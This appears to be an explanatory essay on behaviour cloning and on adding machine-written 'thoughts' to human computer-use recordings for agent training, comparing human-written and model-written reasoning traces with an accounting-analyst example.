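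J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total loss over a task in which each step's loss is between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is the clone's average error rate in the situations the expert encountered. T is squared because the first error could come at any of T steps and could spoil up to T steps.

For the analyst's task, T²ε is 240² × 0.01, or 576. The total loss over 240 steps can't exceed 240, so the bound is true but useless here. It is informative only when the error rate is below 1/240, or about 0.42%.

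More specific assumptions give more useful numbers. If each error affects only its own step, the clone should expect 2.4 bad steps. If the first error ruins everything after it, the expected number is about 150. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for an intermediate case, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε + 1/2

With the same T and ε, this comes to about 96 mistakes. The formula fits a series of yes-or-no answers in which one error puts the model on the wrong track until it makes another error.

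Much therefore depends on whether the clone can recover from its errors. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, which trains a clone, lets it act, has the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches, and then continues training on the original recordings and these corrections together. If an expert could repair any single error at an extra cost of at most u, the expected cost of errors grows only as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. With u = 3, this is 7.2 for the analyst's task. Opening the wrong file might add three steps, but u would have to be larger if the clone could send an email that wrongly accuses a director of theft.

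Length may matter less than these calculations suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that an error rate isn't fixed, since it falls as a developer adds recordings, and each longer recording contains more examples. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall in total reward is at most:

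8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recordings. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose the only reward is 1, given for a correct final report. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the clone's chance of producing a correct report is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has 24 steps or 240.

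In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't significantly increase the shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among those the clone could learn. The experiments ensured this by using a neural network as the expert and giving the clone the same architecture. The requirement fails when an analyst acts on a phone call that the clone can't see. People are also inconsistent. If the analyst sometimes stops at a £310 gap and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason, the guarantee weakens, and halving the shortfall can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The guarantee also covers only new tasks of the kind in the recordings. A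 clone could learn either of the analyst's possible rules and satisfy it perfectly until the £4,000 discrepancy turned up.

### What narrows the options

The table of 72 discrepancies is artificial, and real recordings will usually contain exceptions to its pattern. Suppose 2% of discrepancies are small ones with new suppliers or large ones with old suppliers. A set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of these, but a set of 150 has only a 5% chance. More data can therefore separate the two rules if the work varies enough, although the analyst's action in a single exception might just be a lapse.

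Pooling demonstrations from many experts could provide this variety, but it can also mix different ways of doing the task. Michie cites a review of cloning in four areas, including flying and crane control, which found that the best clones always came from one person's examples. Bain and Sammut kept their pilots' data separate because the pilots flew the same route in different ways. A model trained on ten analysts who each use a different cut-off may learn an average that none of them uses.

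Corrections can be much more efficient than extra recordings if the developer chooses the cases well. Foster and colleagues construct an example in which one situation would reveal the expert's policy, but the expert never enters it. Neither recordings nor ordinary DAgger can help, but a learner that deliberately enters that situation and asks the expert what to do can identify the policy almost at once. Similarly, the developer could show the analyst a £4,000 discrepancy with a long-standing supplier and see what she does.

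The third source of help is pretraining, which early work on cloning didn't have. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including accounting manuals, and it may favour sensible rules before it sees any recordings. Its conclusion then depends on how likely each rule seemed beforehand as well as on how well the rule fits the actions, as it did for the observer of the coloured tiles.

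The two rules fit the analyst's recordings equally well, so the recordings don't change their relative odds. If the model initially assigns the £1,000 cut-off nine times the probability of the supplier rule, that ratio will be the same at the end. Favouring the cut-off will often be right, because most analysts probably do care about size. But the model has then recovered only what accountants usually do, and it will be wrong about an unusual analyst. This is a serious limitation if a developer is paying for recordings of an exceptional expert.

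Some recent evidence suggests that language models can infer useful things from demonstrations. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks what someone does in a browser, infers the subtasks and draws them as a diagram that the person can edit. In a study with 12 people and three web tasks, the system captured participants' intentions and preferred ways of working better than either written instructions to an agent or workflows built by hand.

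The editing was part of the system, though, so this is evidence about demonstrations with corrections. Li and colleagues illustrate the system with a shopper who looks up a phone's specifications and then reads reviews of it. The system infers that the reviews have to come second, and the shopper has to change the diagram because the order was accidental. A single recording shows the order of the steps but not whether that order mattered.

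Cho and colleagues' study of maths tutors offers some weaker support. However, bare actions don't seem to be enough to train computer-using agents, even when the model has knowledge from pretraining. *OpenCUA* reports poor results from training on situations and actions without text giving reasons.

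## Who writes the missing thoughts in agent training data?

A silent recording contains no thoughts for an agent to learn from, so developers often have another language model write them. The model looks at what a person did and writes, in the first person, what the person might have been thinking. Someone who sees a reconstructed thought like "I should compare the totals first" beside a real person's click in the dataset could easily assume that the person thought it.

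### From clicks to thoughts

The recordings in *OpenCUA* came from 634 people, including students, crowd workers and the staff of annotation companies. They worked through about ten tasks an hour. GPT-4o classified 12.9% of the tasks as involving professional knowledge, so most of the collection shows ordinary computer use.

The software that compressed the recordings into steps removed the path of the pointer, joined key presses into strings of text, and merged scrolls in the same direction. If the analyst scrolled to the £310 gap, paused for four seconds and scrolled on, the compressed recording could contain one long scroll with no sign of the pause.

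Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then did three jobs:

1. As the reflector, it compared the screen before and after each action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. It explained what was wrong with the bad steps, which training then skipped, and described what the good ones had changed.
2. As the generator, it wrote the thought. Its input included the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the action itself. For mouse actions, a red marker showed where the person had clicked.
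3. As the summariser, it rewrote vague task descriptions and scored each recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matched the goal.

The person explained their purpose only in the task description, which the summariser could rewrite. Generating the text cost about $0.60 per task. Paying people to make the recordings cost about $20,000 in total, or less than a dollar per task.

The reflector also relies on the model's idea of which steps are necessary. If the analyst opens an old file to see what the company's invoices used to look like, the reflector could label that step redundant, and training would then skip something a beginner wouldn't have thought to do.

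### How much did the thoughts help?

*OpenCUA* reports that an agent trained on about 27,000 trajectories without added thoughts completed 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. The project's largest model later reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark. The added thoughts can't explain the whole rise, because the later model also had 72 billion parameters and was trained on more human recordings, plus 8,000 trajectories from an agent that used OpenAI's o3 model. It could also take up to 100 steps per task.

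A smaller model, trained with the project's full recipe on about 27,000 trajectories, reached 18.5%. This result is more comparable to the 4.4%, but the full recipe also includes general text and image data and a history of three screenshots.

The controlled test of the thoughts used a 7-billion-parameter model and 17,000 trajectories. The model completed 11.5% of the tasks with short thoughts and 15.3% with longer thoughts that reflected on errors. Both versions had thoughts, so the test doesn't show how either style of reconstructed reasoning compares with none. The gap is also only about 14 tasks. If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

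Another test varied how much the trained model wrote before acting. The model completed 16.9% of tasks when it wrote only a short description of the action, 18.5% when it wrote a thought first, and 17.6% when it also described the screen. Since it kept most of its ability without the thought, the thoughts may have helped mainly during training, or other parts of the recipe may account for most of its ability.

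All of these figures count completed tasks. They don't measure how closely Claude's text matched what anyone had been thinking.

### When the person was already talking

*VideoAgentTrek* had more information to draw on, because it started from 39,000 YouTube tutorials and looked for videos with English captions. One model found the actions in each video and another worked out their details, such as where the presenter had clicked. GPT-5 then wrote a thought of four to eight sentences for each action. It received the screen before and after the action, and the presenter's words from a minute before it to a minute after.

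GPT-5 had instructions to treat this speech as "a weak hint for why" and to prefer the screenshots if the two conflicted. Some caution is sensible, because captions contain mistakes and a presenter may be talking about something else by the time of the click. But the speech was the only direct evidence of the presenter's reasons, since a screenshot can show that a menu opened without showing why the presenter wanted it open.

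The instructions also required GPT-5 to avoid hedging and to include the evidence without mentioning transcripts or frames, so a reader can't tell which parts of a thought came from the presenter and which from GPT-5.

Even the actions were partly guesswork. People checked 500 of them and judged that 65.8% had details that could have produced the change on the screen. In many of the other cases, GPT-5 presumably wrote an explanation for something the presenter hadn't done, much as people in the photograph experiment explained a choice they hadn't made.

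Training on the videos raised success on the revised OSWorld from 9.3% to 15.8%. This training added 1.52 million steps and their thoughts together, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the thoughts contributed.

### How the writer chooses between reasons

A model that reconstructs a thought is making an inference, which Bayes' rule describes:

P(t | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, t) × P(t | s)

Here t is a possible thought, s is the situation and a is the recorded action. P(a | s, t) is the probability that someone with that thought in that situation would take the action. P(t | s) is the writer's prior, the probability it assigns to the thought before it is given the action. Language models may not calculate this explicitly, but the rule gives the best inference they could make from a silent recording.

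Suppose a writer is working on action 58, where the analyst scrolls past the £310 gap. The numbers are invented:

| What she might be thinking | Prior | Chance she scrolls on | Probability given the scroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is too small to affect the loan | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| The gap is bank charges | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Something else, because she hasn't seen the gap | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
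| The gap needs an explanation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The scroll almost rules out the last possibility but doesn't separate the first two, so "too small" is still twice as likely as "bank charges". A writer with those two priors swapped would reach the opposite conclusion from the same recording. A writer who reconstructs the reasoning is therefore choosing between the two based on assumptions about what accountants usually think.

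The finished text can also hide how uncertain the choice of thought was. A writer that always picks the most likely thought will write "too small to affect the loan" beside every scroll like this one. By its own estimates it will be wrong 37% of the time, but the agent will be trained on examples in which the analyst always reasons about size.

Oversights are especially hard to reconstruct. If the analyst didn't see the gap between the two totals, she had no thought about it. The writer is given both totals and told to explain her action, so it will tend to present her oversight as a judgement.

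Speech can help show which thought she had when the action can't. If she mutters "charges, fine", the right-hand side of the formula gains another factor, the probability of those words given each thought. Say she would mutter them 20% of the time if she were thinking about bank charges, and 0.2% of the time if she were thinking about size. The odds then move from 2 to 1 in favour of size to 50 to 1 in favour of bank charges. A writer that treats speech as a weak hint loses much of this correction.

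### Thoughts written with hindsight

The writer sees the analyst's action before producing the thought that is supposed to have led to it. It could still get the proportions of different thoughts right over many recordings if its prior and its predictions matched the analyst's real habits and it sampled thoughts according to their probabilities. But the writer often has other information that the analyst didn't have yet, and its job is to make the action look reasonable.

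In *VideoAgentTrek*, the thought comes before the action in the training text, but GPT-5 is instructed to summarise what changes on the screen after the action. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a milder case. In one example, the search bar contains only "gi", but the generated thought already describes the user typing "GITHUB" to find a program.

That slip is harmless, but others might not be. At action 203, the analyst stops at the payment to a director and opens three more documents. Suppose these show that the payment has no invoice. A writer that has seen the later screens might put "this payment has no invoice" in the thought for action 203. The trained agent will then learn to make the same claim about similar payments before it has opened any documents, and it could repeat the claim in its report.

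To train Tencent's computer-using agent *UI-Mate* (2026), a teacher model adds thoughts to human recordings without changing the person's actions. It works from the same instructions and history that the agent will have. Automatic checks then reject thoughts that don't match the action or that reveal information from the annotations that the agent won't have.

These checks can't make the teacher model's judgement match the expert's. If the teacher would have queried the £310, it has to either invent a reason for scrolling past it or write something the checks may reject. This problem is worst where the two judgements differ most, and those steps are probably the most valuable part of a recording of an exceptional expert.

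### More coherent than speech

Human think-alouds, like the Game of 24 transcripts, are fragmentary. GPT-5 was instructed to reconstruct reasoning in a much more orderly form, stating the aim of every action, the reason for taking it at that point, a breakdown of the step and what it expected to come next. A person who did all this would be explaining the work to an audience rather than thinking aloud.

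The reasoning annotations in *CUA-Suite* average 497 words per step. Its 55 hours of video cover about 10,000 tasks, or roughly 20 seconds per task. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a person could say about 50 words in that time. The average annotation for a single step is therefore about ten times as long as anything the person could have said during the entire task, so it can't be a transcript of thoughts the person had in words.

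The extra coherence also removes information. If the analyst scrolls past 50 entries in silence and then says "hmm, hang on", the change suggests where her attention went and which decision was hard. Writing a fluent paragraph for every step would make the routine scrolling look as deliberate as the decision to stop.

### Written instructions instead of thoughts

Some developers give the reconstructed text to an existing agent as instructions while it works, instead of training on it. In ShowUI-Aloha, a person demonstrates a task, and for each step GPT-4o describes what is on the screen, what the user is thinking, what the action is and what should happen next. The agent then uses these descriptions as a guide to a similar task with different details, such as other file names.

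It completed 217 of 361 tasks, or 60.1%. The best agent without a demonstration had scored 56.4 on OSWorld, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues point out that the figures aren't directly comparable, because their agent had been shown how to do each task. In a fairer comparison on 30 tasks, the agent completed 19 (63.3%) with the text from the demonstration and 11 (36.7%) without it. This is decent evidence that the demonstrations helped, but removing the text took away the descriptions of the actions as well as the supposed thoughts, so the test can't show which mattered.

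*Work2Skill* (2026) moves further from the individual recording by having a model write a "skill", a set of reusable instructions with rules and checks. The model inspects a demonstration and returns to the video when something is unclear. When GPT-5.5 both wrote the skills and did the work, the average score on 64 office and everyday tasks rose from 74.7 to 85.3 out of 100. The score was 77.5 with text that ShowUI-Aloha's method produced from the same demonstrations, and 75.3 with a method that writes tutorials. On altered versions of the tasks, such as booking a flight to another city, the skills raised the score from 73.5 to 81.8.

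The score depended heavily on which model wrote the skills. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrote them from the same demonstrations, GPT-5.5 scored only 75.8, barely more than with no skill. The score also fell by 5.0 to 10.6 points when GPT-5.5 wrote the skills without the still images, the labels of on-screen controls or the keyboard logs. Testing skills written from the task descriptions alone would help show how much of their benefit came from the demonstrators and how much from GPT-5.5's general knowledge of software.

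*Work2Skill* also handles uncertainty better than *VideoAgentTrek* does. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the writer has to either include a check that the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation. For the £310 gap, a skill written this way might include a step to look for a matching bank charge before moving on. That step would be useful even if the analyst had only been thinking about the size of the gap.

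### Replacing the person

Developers can also avoid guessing at a person's thoughts by using agents' own attempts at tasks instead of human demonstrations, and keeping the attempts that succeed. The agent writes a thought before each action, so the outcome can't influence the thought.

*UI-Mate* trained mainly on such attempts and added human recordings to cover natural habits and rare situations that the agents' own attempts missed. The 27-billion-parameter *UI-Mate* model completed 77.0% of tasks on the revised OSWorld, compared with 45.0% for the largest *OpenCUA* model. Like ShowUI-Aloha, it can follow an example of a task. On 33 long office tasks, one example raised its rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. However, those examples came from a stronger agent that had already completed the same tasks, so the improvement isn't evidence about human demonstrations.

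The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. Its developers generate tasks and the files and software they need. Agents attempt the tasks, and automatic checks and an AI evaluator assess the results. If a task remains unsolved, agents can reuse procedures from earlier attempts or restart from a verified halfway point. The broad first stage of training uses more than four million steps from trajectories judged successful. The second stage focuses on long tasks whose results have passed executable checks, and is followed by reinforcement learning. The report calls the selected attempts "demonstrations", although agents produced them.

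The checks favour work whose results a program or another model can verify. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet contains the right total, but it can less easily judge whether an analyst was right to ignore three discrepancies and query a fourth, unless someone has already decided which ones mattered. Human recordings may stay valuable longest for this kind of work, where the reasons are also hardest to reconstruct.

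### Useful reasons with no expert behind them

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between kinds of reconstructed reasoning. At each step of a demonstration, a model proposes some other actions, tries them and observes the results. It then explains in writing why the demonstrated action was better. If the demonstrator clicked on a $15 blue shirt, for example, the model might try a $30 red one and note that it exceeds the customer's $20 budget. Training then teaches the model to write this reasoning and take the demonstrated action.

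They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated actions only | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Actions with reasons, written without trying alternatives | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Actions with reasons, written after trying alternatives | 58.2 | 85.2 |
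| Actions, after learning to predict what actions lead to | 58.6 | 85.9 |

Training agents on reasons written without trying the alternative actions nearly halved their success on WebShop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that these reasons may have contained invented facts. Training on reasons based on the real results of other actions helped, but so did training agents to predict those results without writing any reasons. On these two tests, the benefit may have come from learning what actions lead to rather than from the reasons.

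The explanations had a clearer advantage on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within constraints such as a budget. The same Llama model succeeded on 17.2% of tasks after training on actions only, 25.0% after learning to predict results, and 32.2% after training with the written reasons.

TravelPlanner's training tasks came without demonstrations, so the researchers used language models to help produce them. The reasons nearly doubled the success rate even though there was no human planner whose thinking they could have described. So if adding thoughts to an analyst's recordings brings a similar improvement, a developer can't conclude that the analyst had those thoughts. An agent might learn to check accounts very well from the sentence "this gap is too small to affect the loan", even if the analyst had scrolled on because she thought the £310 was bank charges.

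## Does human reasoning train better models than machine-written reasoning?

If an agent can learn from reasons that no expert ever had, developers may not need to pay experts to talk through their work, because a model could write the reasoning instead. Researchers have compared human and machine-written reasoning mainly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and models trained on machine-written reasoning have usually done better. However, the human text in most of these comparisons was a written solution rather than a recording of someone thinking aloud.

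### A solver who talked while working

The closest test of narration is *REL* (Simonds, Lau and Bandi, December 2024), which used old problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Solvers spoke as they worked, and software transcribed their speech. The paper describes the solvers as graduate-level mathematics students, but a footnote identifies the first author as the annotator, so all the speech may have come from one person.

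In one problem, a frog jumps along lily pads numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the transcript, the solver first thinks there are only three pads, then realises there must be more. The problem looks like a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current position. The solver wonders whether there is a simpler method, can't see one, and considers working backwards. The official AIME solutions leave out this kind of exploration and give only the steps that lead to the answer.

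Simonds and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on 100 worked solutions based on such transcripts. Its score on the 2024 exam rose from 6.7% to 18.9%. When they fine-tuned it on official solutions instead, it scored only 4% to 6%, even with 1,000 of them. The model took the 30-problem exam three times, so it went from 6 correct answers out of 90 to 17. That is a substantial improvement, but the 90 answers aren't independent, because they cover the same 30 problems.

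The 100 solutions also went well beyond what the solvers said. The solvers often struggled to put their implicit steps into words, so Simonds and colleagues had two models expand the transcripts with more brainstorming and checking. One was o1-mini, an early reasoning model (a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). If the solver had got a problem wrong, a model kept the mistake, added a remark about noticing it, and continued with reasoning from the official solution, so the text described a discovery the solver had never made. Human editors then added more checks, because the models' checks tended to be superficial.

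Simonds and colleagues also removed most of the solvers' calculation errors, because in early experiments, training on algebra slips had made models fail at calculations they had previously got right. A developer with recordings of the analyst would also have to choose whether to correct her mistakes. Correcting them would probably produce a better agent, but the text would then show less accurately how she works.

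The speech does seem to have helped. When Simonds and colleagues prompted models to reflect and backtrack without any human examples, the models mostly imitated these behaviors superficially. The trained models used some strategies, such as solving a simpler version of the problem first, only if the human examples had included them. GPT-4o mini also learned faster from solutions by a GPT-4o trained on the human examples than from solutions by ordinary GPT-4o, although the first set had gone through extra rounds of hints and corrections.

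But Simonds and colleagues don't report a score for training on the raw transcripts, or on solutions that o1-mini wrote without them. Some of the rise from 6.7% to 18.9% may therefore be due to o1-mini. Both scores are very low by current standards. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.9% on the same exam for a reasoning model with only 4 billion parameters.

### Fifty human solutions against twenty machine ones

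In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B, into a reasoning model with as few examples as possible. They tested it on 256 competition problems, giving it 64 attempts at each.

Some of the training examples were traces, which are chains of thought that a developer has saved for training. These came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Others came from volunteers who used to compete in mathematics and who wrote solutions to 50 problems, describing their thinking in great detail. The table gives the average success rate on a single attempt:

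| Training text | Examples | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model's traces | 20 | 17.1 |
| Reasoning model's traces | 50 | 19.3 |
| Human solutions, four versions | 50 | 3.9–5.5 |
| Human solutions edited by a model | 50 | 7.8–10.0 |
| Ordinary model's solutions | 2,499–4,953 | 11.1–12.4 |

The four human versions were successive attempts to make the text more like real problem-solving. In the second, the volunteers added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles. In the third, they added simple special cases. In the fourth, they put the steps in the order someone might have discovered them. None of these three did better than the first.

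Length doesn't explain the gap, since the human solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the machine traces about 3,400. When the solutions were written may matter more. Du and colleagues point out that people usually write a solution after solving the problem informally, and put conclusions before the steps that led to them. The volunteers were therefore reconstructing their reasoning, much as a model does when it writes thoughts for a silent recording. Rearranging the steps afterwards could make the text look more exploratory, but it couldn't restore dead ends the volunteers had forgotten.

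Voting helps both kinds of model but doesn't close the gap. When Du and colleagues took the most common of the 64 answers to each problem, the score of the model trained on the first human version rose from 5.5% to 15.2%, and that of the model trained on 50 traces rose from 19.3% to 33.6%. The first model's score nearly tripled, so the human text seems to have made it inconsistent as well as less capable.

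Training on nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary model helped less than training on 20 from a reasoning model, so it wasn't enough for the text to be machine-written.

### Learning from wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that machine-written solutions could train a better model than correct human ones even when every machine solution ended in the wrong answer. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, wrote the machine solutions, and smaller models learned from them. The scores are percentages:

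| Model and test | Human, correct | Machine, right answer | Machine, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, competition maths | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, competition maths | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 28 | 47 | 45 |

For school maths, the models trained on 594 solutions of each kind and were tested on 1,319 problems. The competition test had 500 problems and the programming test had 200. Each score is the best the model reached at any point during training, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

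A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four had fundamental flaws. In one of these, the model counted the same course choices twice and reached the correct total by luck.

Enough errors in the training solutions still lowered scores. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 8% after training on them, less than half its score with human solutions. Correct answers also mattered on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle like the Game of 24, for which there were no human solutions. The same model scored 36% after training on solutions with correct answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

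The human solutions in this study were the reference answers that come with standard datasets. These resemble a think-aloud even less than the volunteers' solutions do, so the study tests polished human writing and provides little evidence about speech.

### Steps that people leave out

Polished solutions may train models badly because they omit the exploration that led to the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), using 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Each trace consisted of a long exploration followed by a clean, step-by-step solution. Training on the full traces raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 66.3%. Training on only the clean solutions lowered it from 54.2% to 49.5%.

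This fits the poor results with official solutions in *REL*. It is also a warning for anyone recording experts who explain their work to an audience, because these experts tend to describe the steps that worked and skip the options they rejected.

However, a model doesn't need every step. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained the same model on 1,000 traces, either whole or with the middle removed. The model averaged 75.2% on three tests when trained on only the beginnings and ends, and 73.5% when trained on the full traces. Most of that difference comes from about one extra problem on a 30-problem AIME exam, but two smaller models also did slightly better with the shortened traces. Hwang and colleagues think that the middle often contains repeated checks and that a model can fill the gap from what it already knows.

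On this view, gaps in an expert's speech are harmful only where the model would fill them wrongly. The analyst's "charges, fine" might be enough for a model that already knows to look for bank charges. Her silence at action 176 would be harder to fill, because the model can't know about the phone call.

Raw speech would probably have many such gaps. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people solving problems that needed no special knowledge. The median transcript had 326 words, and 38% of the attempts were correct. Recordings like these would give a developer short and often mistaken reasoning to train on, although experts should do better on work they know well.

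### Unfamiliar wording

Human text may also be harder for a model to learn from because people express things differently. Researchers often measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

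Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions to the competition problems without adding any details. Training on the paraphrases raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 17% to 20%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. The larger model also scored higher when trained on the paraphrases than on Gemma's own solutions. The gains from paraphrasing are good evidence that wording matters, since the mathematical content should have been the same.

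Perplexity itself barely fell, though, from 4.00 to 3.87, so the typical probability of each token rose from 25.0% to 25.8%. Paraphrasing may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the style more uniform. Du and colleagues suspected that their human solutions did badly partly because several people with different styles wrote them.

Familiar wording can't be the whole explanation either. At the start of training, the small model predicted Gemma's nonsensical solutions about as well as Gemma's correct ones, and both much better than the human solutions. But training on the nonsensical solutions produced the worst model.

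Even machine-written reasoning can suit a model badly when it comes from another model, including a more capable one. Fan and colleagues wanted to teach Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, to reason more briefly. Before training, it scored 73.3% and 40.0% on two competition exams of only 30 problems each. After training on its own reasoning traces, it scored 50.0% and 53.3%. After training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%.

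If familiarity helps, developers have a reason to let a model rewrite what experts say, but the rewriting may remove what is distinctive about their speech, including signs of doubt. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared students' think-alouds with a model's attempts to continue them, and found the model's versions too coherent, wordy and confident.

### Learning a way of working

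Training on twenty traces may change how a model uses what it has already learned, so that it tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. Twenty traces are too few to teach it much new mathematics.

Li and colleagues found strong support for this by damaging their traces in different ways. The model still averaged 63.1% when it trained only on traces with wrong answers, 62.0% when they replaced 70% of the digits with random ones, and 63.0% when they removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". Shuffling the steps lowered the score to 56.1%, barely above the 54.2% it had before training. The order of the steps mattered much more than whether each one was true, although replacing every digit lowered the score to 2.7%.

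This may also be why headings such as "But wait..." didn't help the volunteers' solutions. Du and colleagues removed the ten most common such phrases from the machine traces, and a model trained on the edited traces did almost as well. The phrases often accompany a change of approach but don't cause it.

A useful trace doesn't have to be easy for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Three of them learned best from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Short traces that only picked out the relevant facts were among the worst for training. When 100 people rated how well they could follow each step, DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5 and the short ones 4.84. All the traces were machine-written, and the short ones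 may have done badly just because they were short. But a developer who keeps only the clearest narration could be discarding the most useful examples.

These results are less encouraging for an agent meant to copy a particular expert. Suppose a developer randomly changed the sums in the analyst's recordings, so that she seemed to query gaps of £310 and ignore gaps of £31,000. A model might still learn to compare documents and check discrepancies, and it might do well on a general accounting test, but it would not learn how large a gap must be before she queries it. Li and colleagues showed that wrong content does little damage when a model already knows the subject, but a model doesn't already know the analyst's judgement.

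### DeepSeek's case against relying on people

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that the key to better reasoning lies in hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power for reinforcement learning, "not in large-scale human annotation". With a reliable check, a model can make and score as many attempts as its computing power allows, without waiting for people to write solutions. It can also find methods that no person would have demonstrated.

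Machine-written reasoning is appealing because no person has to explain anything. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a small-scale project from November 2026, trained a model on 37,201 visual puzzles with answers but no reasoning. The model then scored about 2% on a hidden test, close to the 1.5% it had scored before this training with its reasoning turned off. But with reasoning turned on, the original model could already solve 959 of 1,076 official training puzzles, and those successful attempts provided reasoning traces for the next round of training.

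DeepSeek's argument has an exception. For tasks whose results couldn't be scored reliably, its developers still had people create training data and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Much of the work companies want to record, including the analyst's, can't be scored reliably either.

People also influence machine-written reasoning indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that DeepSeek probably filtered its training data heavily, and corrected some of it, to favour certain patterns of reasoning. The model's human-like habits may come partly from those choices. If so, some comparisons of human and machine reasoning set unselected human text against machine text that people carefully selected.

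### Thoughts matched to actions

Mathematics differs from agent work in that the reasoning leads to one answer at the end. An agent's thoughts have to guide a series of actions. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune gave early evidence that training on such thoughts can help. Their agent followed instructions in a simple simulated world. One part of the model wrote a thought, and another part chose an action based on it. In simplified form, training increased this sum at every step:

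log p(thought | situation, earlier thoughts) + log p(action | situation, thought)

An agent trained to imitate thoughts as well as actions did better than one trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates only actions. It also did better than an agent with nearly the same design that wasn't trained to imitate the thoughts, so the added components alone don't explain the improvement.

The thoughts came from a program that could solve the tasks, although the paper's subtitle mentions imitating human thinking. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal states into sentences. These sentences accurately described what determined each action, which a person's narration often doesn't. The experiment therefore suggests how valuable faithful narration could be, but it doesn't show that people can provide it. Whether a language model acts on the thoughts it has learned to write is a separate question.

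A more recent comparison involves agents that use websites. In *Weasel*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 10,000 steps from an existing collection. They kept the actions but replaced another model's reasoning with Qwen3-8B's own explanation of each action. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, this replacement raised success from 16.5% to 18.2% when they picked the steps at random, and from 17.0% to 21.2% when they selected the most informative ones. Without any of this training, the model completed 16.4% of the tasks.

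These results point in the same direction as the mathematics results, in which models learned better from familiar text. But the larger improvement is only about seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The new explanations were also longer on average than the old ones, and neither set was written by a person.

There seems to be no published test of whether an agent learns long tasks better from experts' narration than from machine-written reasoning about the same actions. Some developers start with machine-written reasoning. For its computer-using agent, *EvoCUA* (2026) used a model to write reasons for actions already recorded.

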